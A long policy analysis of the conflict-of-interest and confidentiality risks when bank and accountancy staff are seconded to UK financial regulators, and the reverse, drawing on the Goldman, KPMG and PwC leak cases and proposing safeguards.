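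The short length of secondments affects the risk of capture in two opposing ways. SEC accountants were most likely to miss their former firm's errors in their first few years, and a secondee leaves before that period ends. But the SEC seems to keep new accountants away from such cases. Their chance of reviewing a company audited by their former firm was only 3% in their first year and 25% in their second, McCombs School of Business reports. Under the same practice, a secondee who stayed for twelve months would rarely review a company audited by their own firm.

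Keeping secondees away from their home organisation's file would help less if their sympathies extended beyond that organisation, and the SEC study suggests that they might. The accountants were lenient towards companies they had perhaps never worked with, because a familiar firm had handled those companies' figures. The mortgage modeller could be kept away from the home bank's file and still be lenient towards every lender that estimates its losses the same way. A secondee from a consultancy might also be lenient towards models that the consultancy had designed for its clients.

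Byard (2020), in *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door*, defends the SEC's use of people from accountancy firms partly on the grounds that they lack formal power. Byard, who spent a year as an academic fellow in the chief accountant's office, points out that its staff advise the commissioners, who also hear other advice and make the decisions. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, likewise see the neglected risk at the top of the SEC, among the heads of its divisions.

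But the accountants who missed errors did routine reviews in teams rather than heading divisions, and a team could do markedly worse when only one member had worked for the auditor. The other members could have asked the questions this person left out but mostly didn't, perhaps because they assumed that someone who knew the firm would have asked if there were anything to find. A supervisory team that borrows a specialist because nobody else understands the subject would be even more likely to assume this.

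## Conflicts of interest and the safeguards for incoming secondees

A bank employee seconded to a regulator is still employed by the bank, so the regulator can limit what the conflict of interest affects but cannot remove the conflict. UK regulators mostly limit it with rules they wrote for their own staff, and some of those rules are poorly suited to secondees.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

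A person has an actual conflict when a private interest bears on work they are doing now. A potential conflict would become actual if something foreseeable happened. A perceived conflict exists when a reasonable outsider might think a private interest is affecting the work, whether or not it is.

The mortgage modeller on loan to the PRA would have an actual conflict if a manager asked them to review the home bank's own model. If the home bank planned to submit a new model in the spring, the modeller would have a potential conflict in January. A perceived conflict could arise if the modeller's team approved the home bank's model while the modeller was working on something else. A rival bank whose model the team had just rejected might reasonably wonder whether the modeller had influenced the approval.

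Regulators do not always separate the three kinds of conflict. The FCA's *Employee Handbook* (2026) combines potential and perceived conflicts by defining a potential conflict as one where outsiders could perceive an influence. The Bank of England's *Conflicts of interest and the Prudential Regulation Committee*, a code for the committee that takes the PRA's most important decisions, counts any "reasonably likely future interest" as an interest. By that definition, the modeller's next promotion at the bank is already an interest, even if nobody has mentioned it.

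The same code is meant to prevent a perception that a firm connected to a member gains an unfair advantage from "assumed access to information or policy thinking". The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, gives its staff almost the same warning. A secondee who passed nothing on could therefore still cause a perceived conflict if the home bank's rivals believed that the secondee had shared information.

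### Codes of conduct

In 2016 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, published a review of about 80 regulators. The committee wanted the regulators' codes of conduct to cover secondees. Russo examined the FCA, the PRA and the rest of the Bank of England for that review in *The Ethics of Banking and Financial Regulatory Authorities*. Russo accepted that regulators benefit from attracting people from industry, but thought the existing safeguards against capture and the revolving door might not be enough.

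The Committee on Standards in Public Life surveyed the regulators again a year later. Its blog post *Striking the balance* (2017), by former member Richard Thomas, reported that some regulators seemed not to have given the review the attention the committee had hoped for. Others had acted on it, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which was writing a new code for its staff. Thomas quoted replies from five regulators, but none mentioned secondees and none came from the FCA or the Bank.

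The FCA's *Conflict of Interests Policy* (2019) defined employees to include FCA staff on loan to other organisations, but did not mention people on loan to the FCA. The version in the 2026 handbook names secondees among those who must follow it, as the committee wanted. The committee's review may or may not have prompted the change. However, the handbook's introduction omits the conflicts policy from its list of policies that apply to people who are not FCA employees, so a secondee who read only the introduction might think they were exempt.

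The position at the Bank of England, which includes the PRA, is less clear. Everyone who works there confirms on joining, and every year after that, that they have read and are following the Bank's *Our Code*. Its *Financial relationships* policy applies to everyone "working at the Bank", which plainly includes secondees. But its *Personal financial transactions* policy, which limits share dealing, applies to colleagues "employed by the Bank", with consultants, contractors and agency staff given as examples. On a literal reading, this excludes a secondee still employed by a commercial bank. The PRA can easily settle this in the secondment agreement, and may already do so.

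Enforcement is a bigger weakness. The FCA can dismiss an employee who breaks the conflicts policy, but it has to leave it to the home organisation to discipline a secondee, and a bank might be reluctant to punish a breach that helped it.

A code is most useful against someone who knows they are doing a favour. It gives colleagues a clear rule to point to and takes away the excuse of ignorance. It does little about the modeller who honestly believes mortgage records from the 1990s are unreliable, since that modeller would sign the code and then write the same paper.

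### Declarations of interests

FCA staff must declare any post they have held in the past five years with a regulated or listed firm. They must also declare close relatives who work at such firms, and financial ties such as a loan of £10,000 or more that they expect to last at least another six months. Line managers review these declarations, agree any controls and record them in a decision log.

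The FCA has tightened its rule on job offers. In 2019 it encouraged staff to tell human resources about active discussions with a regulated firm. Staff must now tell their line manager once such discussions reach the final stage. But a secondee already has a job outside the FCA, so they may have no discussions to declare, even though they are more certain than other staff to work for a regulated firm next.

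The rule for leavers would suit secondees better. When someone resigns to join another organisation, their line manager has to consider which decisions they will make and what they will learn during the notice period, and then put controls in place. A secondee is in effect working out a notice period from the first day. If the manager made the same assessment at the start, the controls would cover the whole secondment.

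Declaration rules also depend on people disclosing their interests. In March 2017 Charlotte Hogg resigned from the Bank of England, days after becoming a deputy governor, because she had not declared that her brother held a senior job at Barclays. Thomas was probably thinking of this when he wrote that events at the Bank had shown the harm done by neglecting ethical standards. A secondee could hardly hide their employer, but might not declare a deferred bonus or a manager's promise of promotion.

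Secondees from accountancy and law firms may have conflicts they don't know about, because their firm has other clients and lends out other staff. This seems to have worried Parliament in 2015. At a hearing that February, the MP Mark Garnier reminded the FCA's Martin Wheatley that he had promised the Treasury Committee more detail on secondees going to banks, apparently from firms that provide services to those banks. Seven weeks later the committee published a letter from Wheatley on "Secondment Risk". UK Parliament's *Financial Conduct Authority hearings* (2015) lists only the letter's title and date.

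Garnier's reminder suggests that the letter was about staff that accountants and similar firms had seconded to banks. If so, its title is poor evidence that the FCA saw its own secondees as a risk.

An accountancy firm's secondments to a regulator can still conflict with its secondments to banks. The firm could have one employee at the FCA and another at a bank the FCA is investigating, without either knowing about the other. The FCA would have to ask the firm to declare such secondments, because the secondee might not know about them.

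### Shares and deferred pay

FCA staff may not buy shares in any firm the FCA regulates. People who already own such shares when they join may keep them, but they need permission to sell, which the FCA is likely to refuse except in exceptional circumstances. These rules make it harder to trade on inside information, but they also mean that a banker who arrives with shares in the home bank will probably still own them when the secondment ends.

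Banks often pay part of a senior employee's bonus in shares that the employee receives years later. In 2019, the FCA listed deferred pay as a possible conflict of interest. Under the Bank of England's stricter code for its committee, deferred pay from a regulated firm may disqualify someone from membership unless it is a small part of their wealth or an outside manager controls it.

For most secondees, though, shares probably matter less than career prospects at the home bank. Suppose the mortgage modeller owns £40,000 of the bank's shares, and a decision that requires the bank to hold £110 million more capital lowers its share price by 1%. The modeller would lose £400. A promotion worth £10,000 a year would matter far more, and limits on shareholdings don't address that incentive.

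### Who pays the salary

If the home bank pays the modeller's salary during the secondment, it is subsidising its own supervisor. The subsidy would end if the PRA reimbursed the bank in full, but the bank would still pay the modeller through its payroll.

American federal law is much stricter. Section 209 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for anyone except the government to pay executive-branch employees a salary, or supplement their salary, for their government work. Accepting such a payment is also a crime. This helps explain why the SEC's accounting fellows have to resign from their firms instead of coming on loan.

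The law still lets government employees stay in a former employer's pension plan, and it exempts technology workers whom companies lend to agencies under an exchange scheme Congress created in 2002. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Boeing had not broken the law by giving five executives lump sums to make up for the income they expected to lose, because it paid them before they joined the government. A bank could do the same for an employee who resigned to join a regulator, and the employee might well feel grateful to the bank.

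Even if outside pay were banned completely, the bank would still decide a seconded modeller's next promotion. A secondment agreement could reduce the bank's influence by fixing the modeller's bonus for the year in advance or basing it on the PRA's appraisal. The bank could then reward leniency only later, when other managers and other work would also affect the modeller's career.

### Recusal and its two gaps

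Recusal keeps a person out of a matter in which they have a conflict. On the Bank's committee, a member declares the interest and the committee decides how to handle it. The committee can withhold papers from the member and exclude them from the discussion or the decision, and the minutes record the steps it takes. Withholding papers is important for a secondee, who could otherwise learn what the PRA thinks of the home bank just by reading them.

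Recusal for ordinary staff depends more on managers, who under the FCA's 2019 policy could accept a declaration alone, exclude the person from discussions or decisions, or take them off the project. For secondees, an automatic ban on work about their home firm, like the one for SEC fellows, would be safer. The conflict is obvious before they arrive, and a manager who has borrowed someone for scarce expertise will be tempted to use it anyway.

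Under *Our Code*, a Bank employee with a close relative at a regulated firm may be unable to supervise that firm. It would be inconsistent to restrict these employees but let a secondee supervise the firm that seconded them.

Even strict recusal has two gaps. The first is that the modeller can still affect the home bank's competitors. If the modeller persuades the PRA to raise the average risk weight on a rival's £20 billion of mortgages from 10% to 12%, the rival needs another £44 million of capital at the 11% requirement and will find it harder to undercut the home bank. This problem is hard to detect because the modeller may be right about the rival's model.

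The second gap is that rules for the whole sector also apply to the home bank. Suppose that reviewing the home bank's own model could change its risk weight by one percentage point, or £22 million of capital, while the choice of recession that all lenders must use could change it by five points, or £110 million. The modeller could then save the bank more capital by working on the general rule than by working on the bank's file, but ordinary recusal would only prevent work on the file.

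Section 208 of title 18, the main American criminal law on officials' financial interests, largely closes the second gap. It bars federal employees from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of an organisation that employs them or has agreed to hire them. A particular matter can include a rule for a defined group, such as mortgage lenders, but not a broad policy that affects many different interests. A federal official with a job waiting at a bank therefore normally could not help write the rule on mortgage models.

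The law is less helpful when a decision concerns the home bank's competitors. It applies only if the decision would have a direct and predictable effect on the home bank's finances, and the effect of requiring one rival among many to hold more capital would often be too remote. Agencies can also grant waivers. One standing exemption lets academics on leave from a university work on general rules that affect the university only as one of a group. Bankers on leave have no equivalent exemption, presumably because a university usually has less money at stake in such rules than a bank does.

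Closing both gaps completely could leave the modeller with nothing to do, because the PRA would have to keep a mortgage specialist away from the home bank, its rivals and the general rules on mortgages. The Bank's code covers a similar problem for committee members. If a member would have to withdraw so often that they could not do the job properly, the committee must tell the Bank's board and the Treasury.

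A PRA manager could ask the same question before accepting a secondee. The manager could then borrow someone from a firm that the work hardly affects, such as a foreign bank that makes no UK mortgages. Its modellers might know less about British borrowers, but they would have much less at stake when working on the general rule and examining British lenders' models.

### Limits on what secondees decide

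The PRA can borrow a bank's employee as a secondee but would be unlikely to accept the same person on its main committee. Working full-time or part-time for a firm the PRA regulates is likely to disqualify someone from the committee. The Bank of England considers the firm's size and whether the person can influence its strategy or only gives technical advice.

For less senior roles, a sensible rule would let a seconded modeller explain and criticise models while a permanent employee made the recommendation. This would block direct favours, but the modeller could still influence the decision by framing the options. The Prudential Regulation Authority would do better to have a permanent employee draft the options and ask the modeller to comment. It could also require the team to list briefly the options it rejected, with reasons, so that someone outside the team could question those choices.

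### Cooling-off periods

Each member of the Bank's committee agrees with the Bank on a period after leaving during which they need written permission to take a new job. The Bank pays them the equivalent of their fee during that time. A similar restriction would not work for secondees, because they already have a job to return to. A bank that had seconded a modeller would have to keep them idle for months, and somebody would have to pay for that time.

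A narrower restriction could work. For a year after returning to the bank, the modeller could do other work but would not work on the bank's applications to the PRA or contact their former PRA team about its business. The bank would have to accept this in the secondment agreement, since the PRA has no employment contract with the modeller to enforce.

The restriction would slow the modeller's use of PRA contacts, but a colleague at the bank could still ask which arguments the team found convincing. Confidentiality duties would restrict only the confidential parts of the answer.

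### What the safeguards miss

Most of these safeguards deal with the secondee's loyalty to the home organisation, and few affect the other ways a secondee could influence regulation.

| Safeguard | What it limits most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Deliberate favours | Sincere bias |
| Declarations | Hidden financial and personal ties | Known ties that managers ignore |
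| Limits on shareholdings | Gains from investments | Promotion by the home firm |
| Regulator pays the salary | Subsidy and current pay as rewards | Later pay and promotion |
| Recusal | Favours on the home firm's own file | Work on rivals and sector-wide rules |
| Limits on decisions | Direct control of the outcome | Framing of the options |
| Cooling-off period | Access after return | Advice to colleagues at the home firm |
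| Public register | Selection, by revealing who lends staff | Influence inside the team |

The bank's control over whom it sends is the most neglected problem, although it would be easy to address. The PRA could describe the work, ask several lenders for more than one candidate each, and interview the candidates without their managers. It might ask each candidate what their bank's model gets wrong. A modeller who could think of nothing would be a poor choice, whether the reason was loyalty to the bank or a lack of imagination.

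Ties with colleagues are harder to regulate, because a secondee passes on knowledge through the same friendly conversations that build trust. The practical safeguard is to have people who have not worked with the secondee review the home bank's next application.

### Public registers and the Treasury's refusal

The Bank of England publishes a register of interests for its most senior officials, including members of its board and policy committees, according to its *Acting with integrity*. The FCA shares staff declarations only with line managers and others who need to know. The public could not learn from either arrangement which banks had lent staff. If those banks were named, an outsider could at least ask whether one had lent unusually many people or had an important application under review at the time.

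Such names can be hard to get. In November 2026 the campaigning website Abolish Westminster reported that the Treasury had refused its Freedom of Information request for a list of secondments over the previous year. Officials replied that "full details of individual secondments" would amount to personal data (Ramsay, 2026, *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it*). They did disclose that there were 41 secondments into the Treasury and 33 out between October 2025 and September 2026.

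Ramsay objected that the request had not asked for personal data, and that the Treasury had named the companies a year earlier in reply to a similar request. According to that reply, every organisation outside government that had lent staff was a financial or professional services company. John McDonnell, a Labour MP and former shadow chancellor, called the refusal "ludicrous" and said that such decisions increased suspicions of unaccountable corporate influence. The website has appealed.

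Baroness Bennett tabled a written question four days after the article appeared. She asked only for numbers by sector, so the Treasury did not have to defend the refusal in its answer of 4 December. The answer, as recorded by UK Parliament, gave some support to the critics' case by showing that no charity or other non-governmental organisation had seconded anyone to the Treasury. If the two sets of figures count secondments in the same way, the financial sector supplied 20 of the 41 incoming secondees but received only six of the 33 outgoing ones.

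The privacy argument has some merit when there are few secondees. Section 40(2) of the Freedom of Information Act exempts personal data if releasing it would breach data protection law, and an employer's name can help identify someone. The National Archives used this exemption to avoid naming the two government bodies that had each lent it one person. But the Office for National Statistics, which had only three secondees, named all three employers and gave the secondments' start and end dates.

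The argument is weaker for the Treasury, which had 41 secondments. Its wording suggests that it objected to publishing a line of detail for each secondee, which would be reasonable if the line included their dates and job. A list of the organisations that lent staff would reveal much less. The Treasury had already published such a list in May, in Rachel Blake's answer, covering the first months of the disputed year. The energy department also named organisations, in a June 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026).

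Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle either. A parliamentary question in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026) refers to secondment records that the government holds centrally.

In the same answer, Blake gave an assurance that everyone on secondment to the government must follow the Civil Service Code, including its principles of objectivity and impartiality, according to UK Parliament. Outsiders cannot check this assurance without knowing who lent the staff and roughly what they worked on. A register of those details would only show them where to look, because it could not record what a secondee said in a meeting.

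The FCA could publish this information without identifying many people. Once a year, it could list the organisations that lent staff and, separately, the number of secondees who worked in supervision, policy and other areas. It could also give the total these organisations had contributed to secondees' salaries. A journalist might still identify some secondees, but most have probably already listed the secondment on LinkedIn.

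## Confidential information during and after a secondment

When the mortgage modeller's year at the PRA ends, they will know a lot that the home bank would like to know. Some of it is data about other firms, such as a rival's estimates of what it would lose in a recession. Some concerns the PRA's plans, such as an intention to make every lender use data from the early 1990s. The rest is an understanding of how PRA staff think, including which arguments they find weak. British law protects firms' data well and the regulator's plans less well. It can do very little to stop secondees from using their understanding of how staff think, and the FCA has openly allowed its own secondees to do so.

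### Firms' data and section 348

Under *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 348* (2000), information is confidential if it relates to somebody's business or other affairs, the regulator received it for its work, and it is not already public. In general, nobody may disclose it without the consent of whoever supplied it and, if different, whoever it is about. A breach is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

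A rival firm's loss estimates are clearly confidential. A summary isn't confidential if nobody can tell which firm is which, so the PRA could in theory let a secondee work from anonymised figures. But a mortgage specialist might recognise a large lender from the size of its loan book alone, and the figures would then still be confidential.

Section 348 binds anyone the regulator has employed and, since 2013, anyone it has engaged to provide services. A secondee is still the bank's employee, but the wording about services probably covers them. Parliament was clearer elsewhere in the same part of the Act. *Public Record, Disclosure of Information and Co-operation* (2021) requires the FCA to take reasonable steps to stop its staff, including people "acting as" staff, from disclosing certain specially protected information. The difference in wording hardly matters under section 348, which also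 binds everyone who gets the information directly or indirectly from the regulator. If the modeller told a manager at the bank about the rival's losses, the manager could not lawfully pass the figures on either.

Banks have good reason to want this protection. John Griffith-Jones, then the FCA's chairman, told the Treasury Committee in February 2015 that he would expect them to value the certainty that they were sharing information for regulatory purposes. A bank would probably volunteer less to its supervisor if it thought a secondee from a rival might pass its figures to their employer.

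Section 348 gives less protection to the PRA's own plans, because it covers only information that the regulator received. It would probably still cover a plan that revealed what a bank had told the PRA, but it might not cover a decision about which recession scenario all lenders must use. The section also prohibits disclosing information but not using it. If the modeller used the rival's figures to improve the home bank's model and told nobody where the idea came from, it is hard to see what the modeller would have disclosed.

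### Secrecy undertakings

Regulators deal with much of this through undertakings that people sign when they arrive. Everyone who joins the Bank of England signs its *Declaration of secrecy* (2024), which requires the "strictest secrecy" about "information of any kind" that they learn in their duties about the Bank, the PRA, the government or the firms they deal with. That includes plans. They must also not seek to profit, or to reduce a loss, by using the information directly or indirectly. This would cover a modeller who used the rival's figures to earn a bonus, but it is less clear that it would cover one who used them only to help the bank.

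According to the Bank of England's *staff handbook*, the declaration is part of the employment contract for the Bank's own employees. The PRA has no such contract with a secondee, and the secondment may be over before a leak is discovered. The PRA would benefit from requiring the home bank to sign its own promise not to ask for confidential information or use any it receives.

The FCA has its secondees sign a confidentiality agreement and a code of conduct. According to Accountancy Age, the FCA explained in 2015 that it did not intend the agreement to stop secondees from using the benefit of the secondment after returning to their firms. They could use and disclose "information of a general kind concerning the policies and practices of the FCA", but not information about the internal workings of the FCA, or of another public body, which that body could reasonably expect to be confidential.

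The two regulators' rules probably differ less in practice than on paper. An FCA secondee may tell colleagues at their home firm that the regulator dislikes long applications with no summary. A PRA secondee who made the same remark would break the declaration if it were read literally, though the PRA seems very unlikely to object.

### Whether the FCA's permission is a flaw

The permission looks like part of the scheme's purpose. The FCA described its secondments as bringing skills and knowledge to the firms as well as to itself, and a firm that got nothing back would have little reason to lend staff. The public can gain too, because a bank may treat its customers better if a returning secondee explains what the FCA expects of its complaints department.

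Secondees would also be unable to obey a ban, because they cannot forget how supervisors think after working with them for a year. Even honest secondees would break the rule soon after returning to their firms, and might then take the more important rules less seriously.

But the FCA went further and denied that its secondments from the four largest accountancy firms created a conflict of interest, and that denial is much harder to defend. An accountancy firm can tell any bank that pays for its advice what the secondee learned, while a small building society that cannot afford the advice has to guess at the same information.

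One way to judge a piece of general knowledge is to ask whether the FCA would mind publishing it. For example, if supervisors want to see a summary at the front of an application, the FCA loses nothing by telling every firm. If the FCA would mind because firms could use the knowledge to hide problems, the knowledge is too sensitive for one firm to have. The FCA could ask each departing secondee to write down the ten most useful things they had learned about dealing with it, and publish whatever was harmless. The home firm would still benefit from the secondee's experience, but its competitors would get some of the benefit too.

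### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal worked as an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2007 until March 2014, Courthouse News reported. He joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs on 21 July 2014 as a permanent hire, with no arrangement to return. The parties to a later case disagreed about whether he had resigned from the New York Fed or lost his job for poor performance.

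The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), written by an administrative law judge, sets out what followed. Bansal had been the lead examiner of a bank that was a client of his new boss, Joseph Jiampietro. On 18 August Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of an unpublished Federal Reserve framework for examining how banks manage risk, calling it "highly confidential" and asking him not to distribute it. Three days later, text copied or paraphrased from the framework appeared in a Goldman presentation to another bank.

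On 23 September, after dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed, Bansal told Jiampietro that regulators would not raise the client's confidential rating for the quality of its management. A poor rating could obstruct a merger on which Goldman was advising. Within a minute of finishing a call with Bansal, Jiampietro rang the client's chief financial officer and they spoke for an hour. Jiampietro denied passing on the rating in that call, but he shared it with Goldman colleagues the next day.

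Three days after the dinner, Bansal circulated another confidential document during an internal call, and Goldman's legal and compliance departments began to investigate. Goldman dismissed both men on 3 October. According to New York State's financial regulator, Bansal had obtained about 35 confidential documents in all from Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed. The New York Fed dismissed Gross the same month.

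Goldman paid the state regulator $50 million in October 2015. It paid a further $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve Board, which found that Goldman had lacked adequate policies and training on confidential information since at least 2012 (Federal Reserve Board, 2016). Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of confidential information, and both lost the right to work in banking (Federal Reserve Board, 2015). Jiampietro agreed to a permanent ban from the industry more than six years later (Federal Reserve Board, 2022).

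### The US audit regulator and KPMG

The PCAOB found faults in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined in its 2013 inspection round. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team inspecting it. Before he left the PCAOB in April, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB would inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them. These facts come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019), and KPMG admitted them.

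Sweet's new colleagues questioned him about the inspections over lunch on his first day. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf said he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to, POGO reported. Within days Sweet had handed over the list. KPMG had already locked the records of nearly all the audits on it, so the list seems to have led to no changes that year, but it helped the firm prepare for inspectors' questions.

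Later leaks came from people who were still at the PCAOB. Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader, emailed Sweet a confidential document in May 2015 and joined KPMG in August. In March 2016 her former colleague Jeffrey Wada gave her the names of banks whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff reviewed those audits and revised some of the records, and the firm's inspection results improved substantially. Wada leaked another list in early 2017, while seeking a job at KPMG. This time Sweet told auditors outside the small group who knew about the leaks, and one of them reported it.

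KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff in training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of fraud offences in March 2019. The court sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*.

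The convictions did not last. In 2022 an appeals court held in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance knowledge of what an agency would decide, and when, was not government property. According to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023), prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's information was property, as the fraud charges required, and the appeals court sent the case back for dismissal. Holder, who had pleaded guilty, had already served eight months in prison when a judge threw out her convictions, Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported. Sweet's convictions were also thrown out.

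American fraud law therefore turned out to protect a regulator's plans poorly. Section 348 applies whether or not the information counts as property, but it might not cover a British inspection list that the regulator had drawn up itself and that revealed nothing firms had supplied. In that case, the regulator would have to rely mainly on whatever the secondee had signed.

### The Australian Treasury and PwC

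Peter Collins was an international tax partner at PwC in Australia. From 2013 he advised the Australian Treasury, under signed confidentiality agreements, on planned laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He shared the plans with colleagues, who used them to offer multinational clients ways around a law that took effect in January 2016.

In late 2022 the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates Australian tax advisers, cancelled Collins's registration and barred him from reapplying for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest. PwC suffered far greater commercial damage after the Senate published internal emails in May 2023. Its Australian chief executive stepped down, the Treasury referred Collins's conduct to the police, and PwC sold its Australian government consulting business that year for one Australian dollar.

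### How far the leaks apply to secondees

None of the people who passed on the information was a secondee.

| Person | Employer when passing on the information | Tie to the firm that gained |
|---|---|---|
| Rohit Bansal | Goldman Sachs | New employee |
| Jason Gross | New York Fed | Friend and former colleague there |
| Brian Sweet | KPMG | New partner |
| Cynthia Holder | PCAOB, then KPMG | Wanted a job there, then had one |
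| Jeffrey Wada | PCAOB | Wanted a job there |
| Peter Collins | PwC | Partner throughout |

Collins's loyalties were the most like a secondee's, because he stayed at PwC, and the firm could profit from what he learned while he was still advising the Treasury. But he advised it only from outside. A secondee who worked there every day would see much more, although a manager there would also observe more of the secondee's work.

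The Bansal and Sweet cases are a better guide to the weeks after a secondee returns to their employer. Bansal and Sweet both had managers who wanted what they knew and controlled their pay. Sweet had to get used to a new employer's expectations, whereas a returning secondee has probably known the manager for years and may find a casual question over lunch even harder to refuse. But the secondee may be under less pressure to disclose anything, because KPMG hired Sweet partly to improve its inspection results, while a bank may want its modeller back only to build models.

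The cases cannot show how often such leaks happen. Two were discovered through carelessness, when Bansal circulated a document on a call and Sweet talked to the wrong auditors. A secondee who told one trusted colleague about a regulator's plans, without sending an email, would probably never be caught.

### What inside knowledge is worth

KPMG paid Sweet $525,000, more than double his salary of about $240,000 at the PCAOB, according to POGO. Some of the increase was surely for his skill as an auditor. But his manager, Thomas Whittle, told him that he was most valuable on the day he arrived and would become less valuable as the PCAOB changed its staff and found new concerns. Both men described this conversation in court.

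Information about competitors can be valuable too. In 2016 Sweet gave a KPMG partner the PCAOB's confidential criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win a different Spanish bank as a client. The modeller's knowledge of a rival's loss estimates could similarly help the home bank, for example by showing how cheaply the rival could afford to lend.

Confidential knowledge of a regulator's plans loses most of its value once the regulator announces them. If the modeller's bank knew six months early that it would need another £110 million of capital for its mortgages, it could raise the money before other lenders tried to do the same. The modeller's general sense of how the PRA thinks would stay useful for longer, since a team's habits can outlast several of its policies.

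### Limits on access

The most reliable control is to withhold information secondees don't need. Sweet testified that Wada obtained the 2016 names by looking up the KPMG inspection team's schedule in a PCAOB database. If the database had let only that team open the schedule, Wada would have had to ask somebody for it. A record of who opened which files would also have given investigators somewhere to start.

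If strict limits let the modeller see only one lender's model, the modeller could not compare it with others. The PRA could instead let the modeller read rivals' models in its office without copying them, and show only the parts that bear on the question. It could also tell only permanent staff when it will make announcements, since the modeller can explain what is wrong with a recession estimate without knowing when the PRA will act on it.

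### Device and document checks

Blocking personal drives would have made it harder for Sweet to copy his files, and a search of recent downloads before his last day might have revealed what he was collecting. He also took paper documents, some of which he had brought home earlier. A regulator should require secondees to use a laptop and email account it provides from the first day, and should collect every device and document at the end. A secondee who did PRA work on the bank's laptop would leave copies where the PRA could not check them.

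These checks don't stop people from remembering confidential information or passing it on in conversation. According to the indictment, Wada read Holder the full 2017 list during a 48-minute phone call. The checks would also miss leaks from staff who stay at the regulator, like Gross, so a regulator needs to warn a secondee's former colleagues about what they can discuss with the secondee socially.

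### Exit interviews

An exit interview can help an honest secondee who is unsure what they may disclose, though it will not make a dishonest one confess. The FCA's distinction between general practices and confidential internal workings is vague enough to need examples. The interviewer could go through the main projects with the secondee, agree what they may discuss from each, and then have them confirm in writing that they have returned everything.

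The home manager should also get and sign a version of the same list, setting out the questions they must not ask. A manager who had signed it would find it harder to ask those questions or to claim ignorance afterwards. Sweet testified that he knew a direct answer about the inspections would break the PCAOB's ethics code, so he confirmed one inspection with a shrug. Jiampietro claimed that Goldman had never trained him to recognise confidential supervisory information, though he had worked for a bank regulator.

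### Bars on certain work after return

Bansal's case shows how a bar can fail because of its wording. The New York Fed had him sign a form that barred him for a year from knowingly accepting pay as an employee or consultant of the bank he had examined. Goldman's outside lawyers concluded that he could still work on that bank's affairs inside Goldman as long as he did not deal with the bank directly. State regulators disagreed. *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case* reported that the New York Fed's ethics office had told Bansal in writing that he could not work on that client for Goldman until February 2015, and that he had given Goldman the notice. Jiampietro had him join an internal call about the client on Bansal's first day.

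A bar for secondees should therefore state that it covers work behind the scenes, and its length should depend on what the secondee knows. If the modeller had helped to plan the rule on recession data, the bar on related work could last until the PRA published the rule, even if that took eighteen months. A modeller who had seen no plans might need only a short bar. Because the PRA could not watch the modeller at the bank, it could require the bank's compliance department to confirm every few months which projects the modeller was working on.

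## Regulators' staff seconded to industry

The PRA could also send one of its own supervisors to work at a bank for a year to learn how banks build mortgage models. The supervisor would gain the kind of practical understanding the Lords committee wanted by finding out which data the bank's modellers argue about, how often senior managers overrule them, and how much work it takes to answer a PRA request for figures.

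Both regulators have sent staff to regulated firms, but neither told the committee what the staff did there or whether they became better supervisors. The risks of these secondments are easier to describe than the benefits, and they differ from the risks of seconding bankers to a regulator.

### What can go wrong at the bank

A supervisor seconded to a bank makes no regulatory decisions while there, so outward secondments are a less immediate threat to regulation than inward ones. Most of the danger comes after the secondment, although a supervisor who hopes to be sent to a particular bank might treat it leniently beforehand. The regulator can reduce that temptation by choosing the host itself.

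A PRA supervisor who spends a year on secondment to a bank can see what it pays, while the bank can judge how good they are. If the supervisor returns to the PRA hoping for a job at the bank, they will be in much the same position as the American patent examiners who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

The supervisor may also start to see regulation as the bank does, even if they don't want a job there. A bank manager sets their work, and good work helps the bank. After a few months of gathering figures for the PRA, they may sincerely believe that most of its requests are pointless. Some may well be, and the PRA would benefit from hearing about it. But it would be a problem if the supervisor came back with the bank's view of everything.

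The bank also learns from the supervisor. A bank that lends a modeller to the PRA must wait until the modeller returns to learn how the PRA thinks, but a bank that hosts a supervisor can ask informally how the PRA would react to a draft application. Confidentiality law would do little to prevent this. The secondment agreement should at least keep the supervisor away from anything the bank is preparing to send to the regulator.

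The secondment agreement should also cover what happens if the supervisor discovers wrongdoing. A bank is unlikely to welcome a secondee who reports every mistake to the PRA, but the PRA could hardly let its own employee keep quiet about hidden losses. A sensible agreement would require the supervisor to report serious breaches and leave minor ones to the bank's compliance department. Both sides would need to accept this before the secondment began.

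### Whether the regulator gets the skill back

The PRA can decide where the supervisor works after the secondment, but it cannot stop them from resigning. Few FCA staff leave voluntarily, but someone who has just spent a year proving their worth to a bank is more likely than most to receive an offer. The regulator could ask the host to promise not to hire the secondee for a year or two after the return, but this would not bind other banks, which might also want to hire them.

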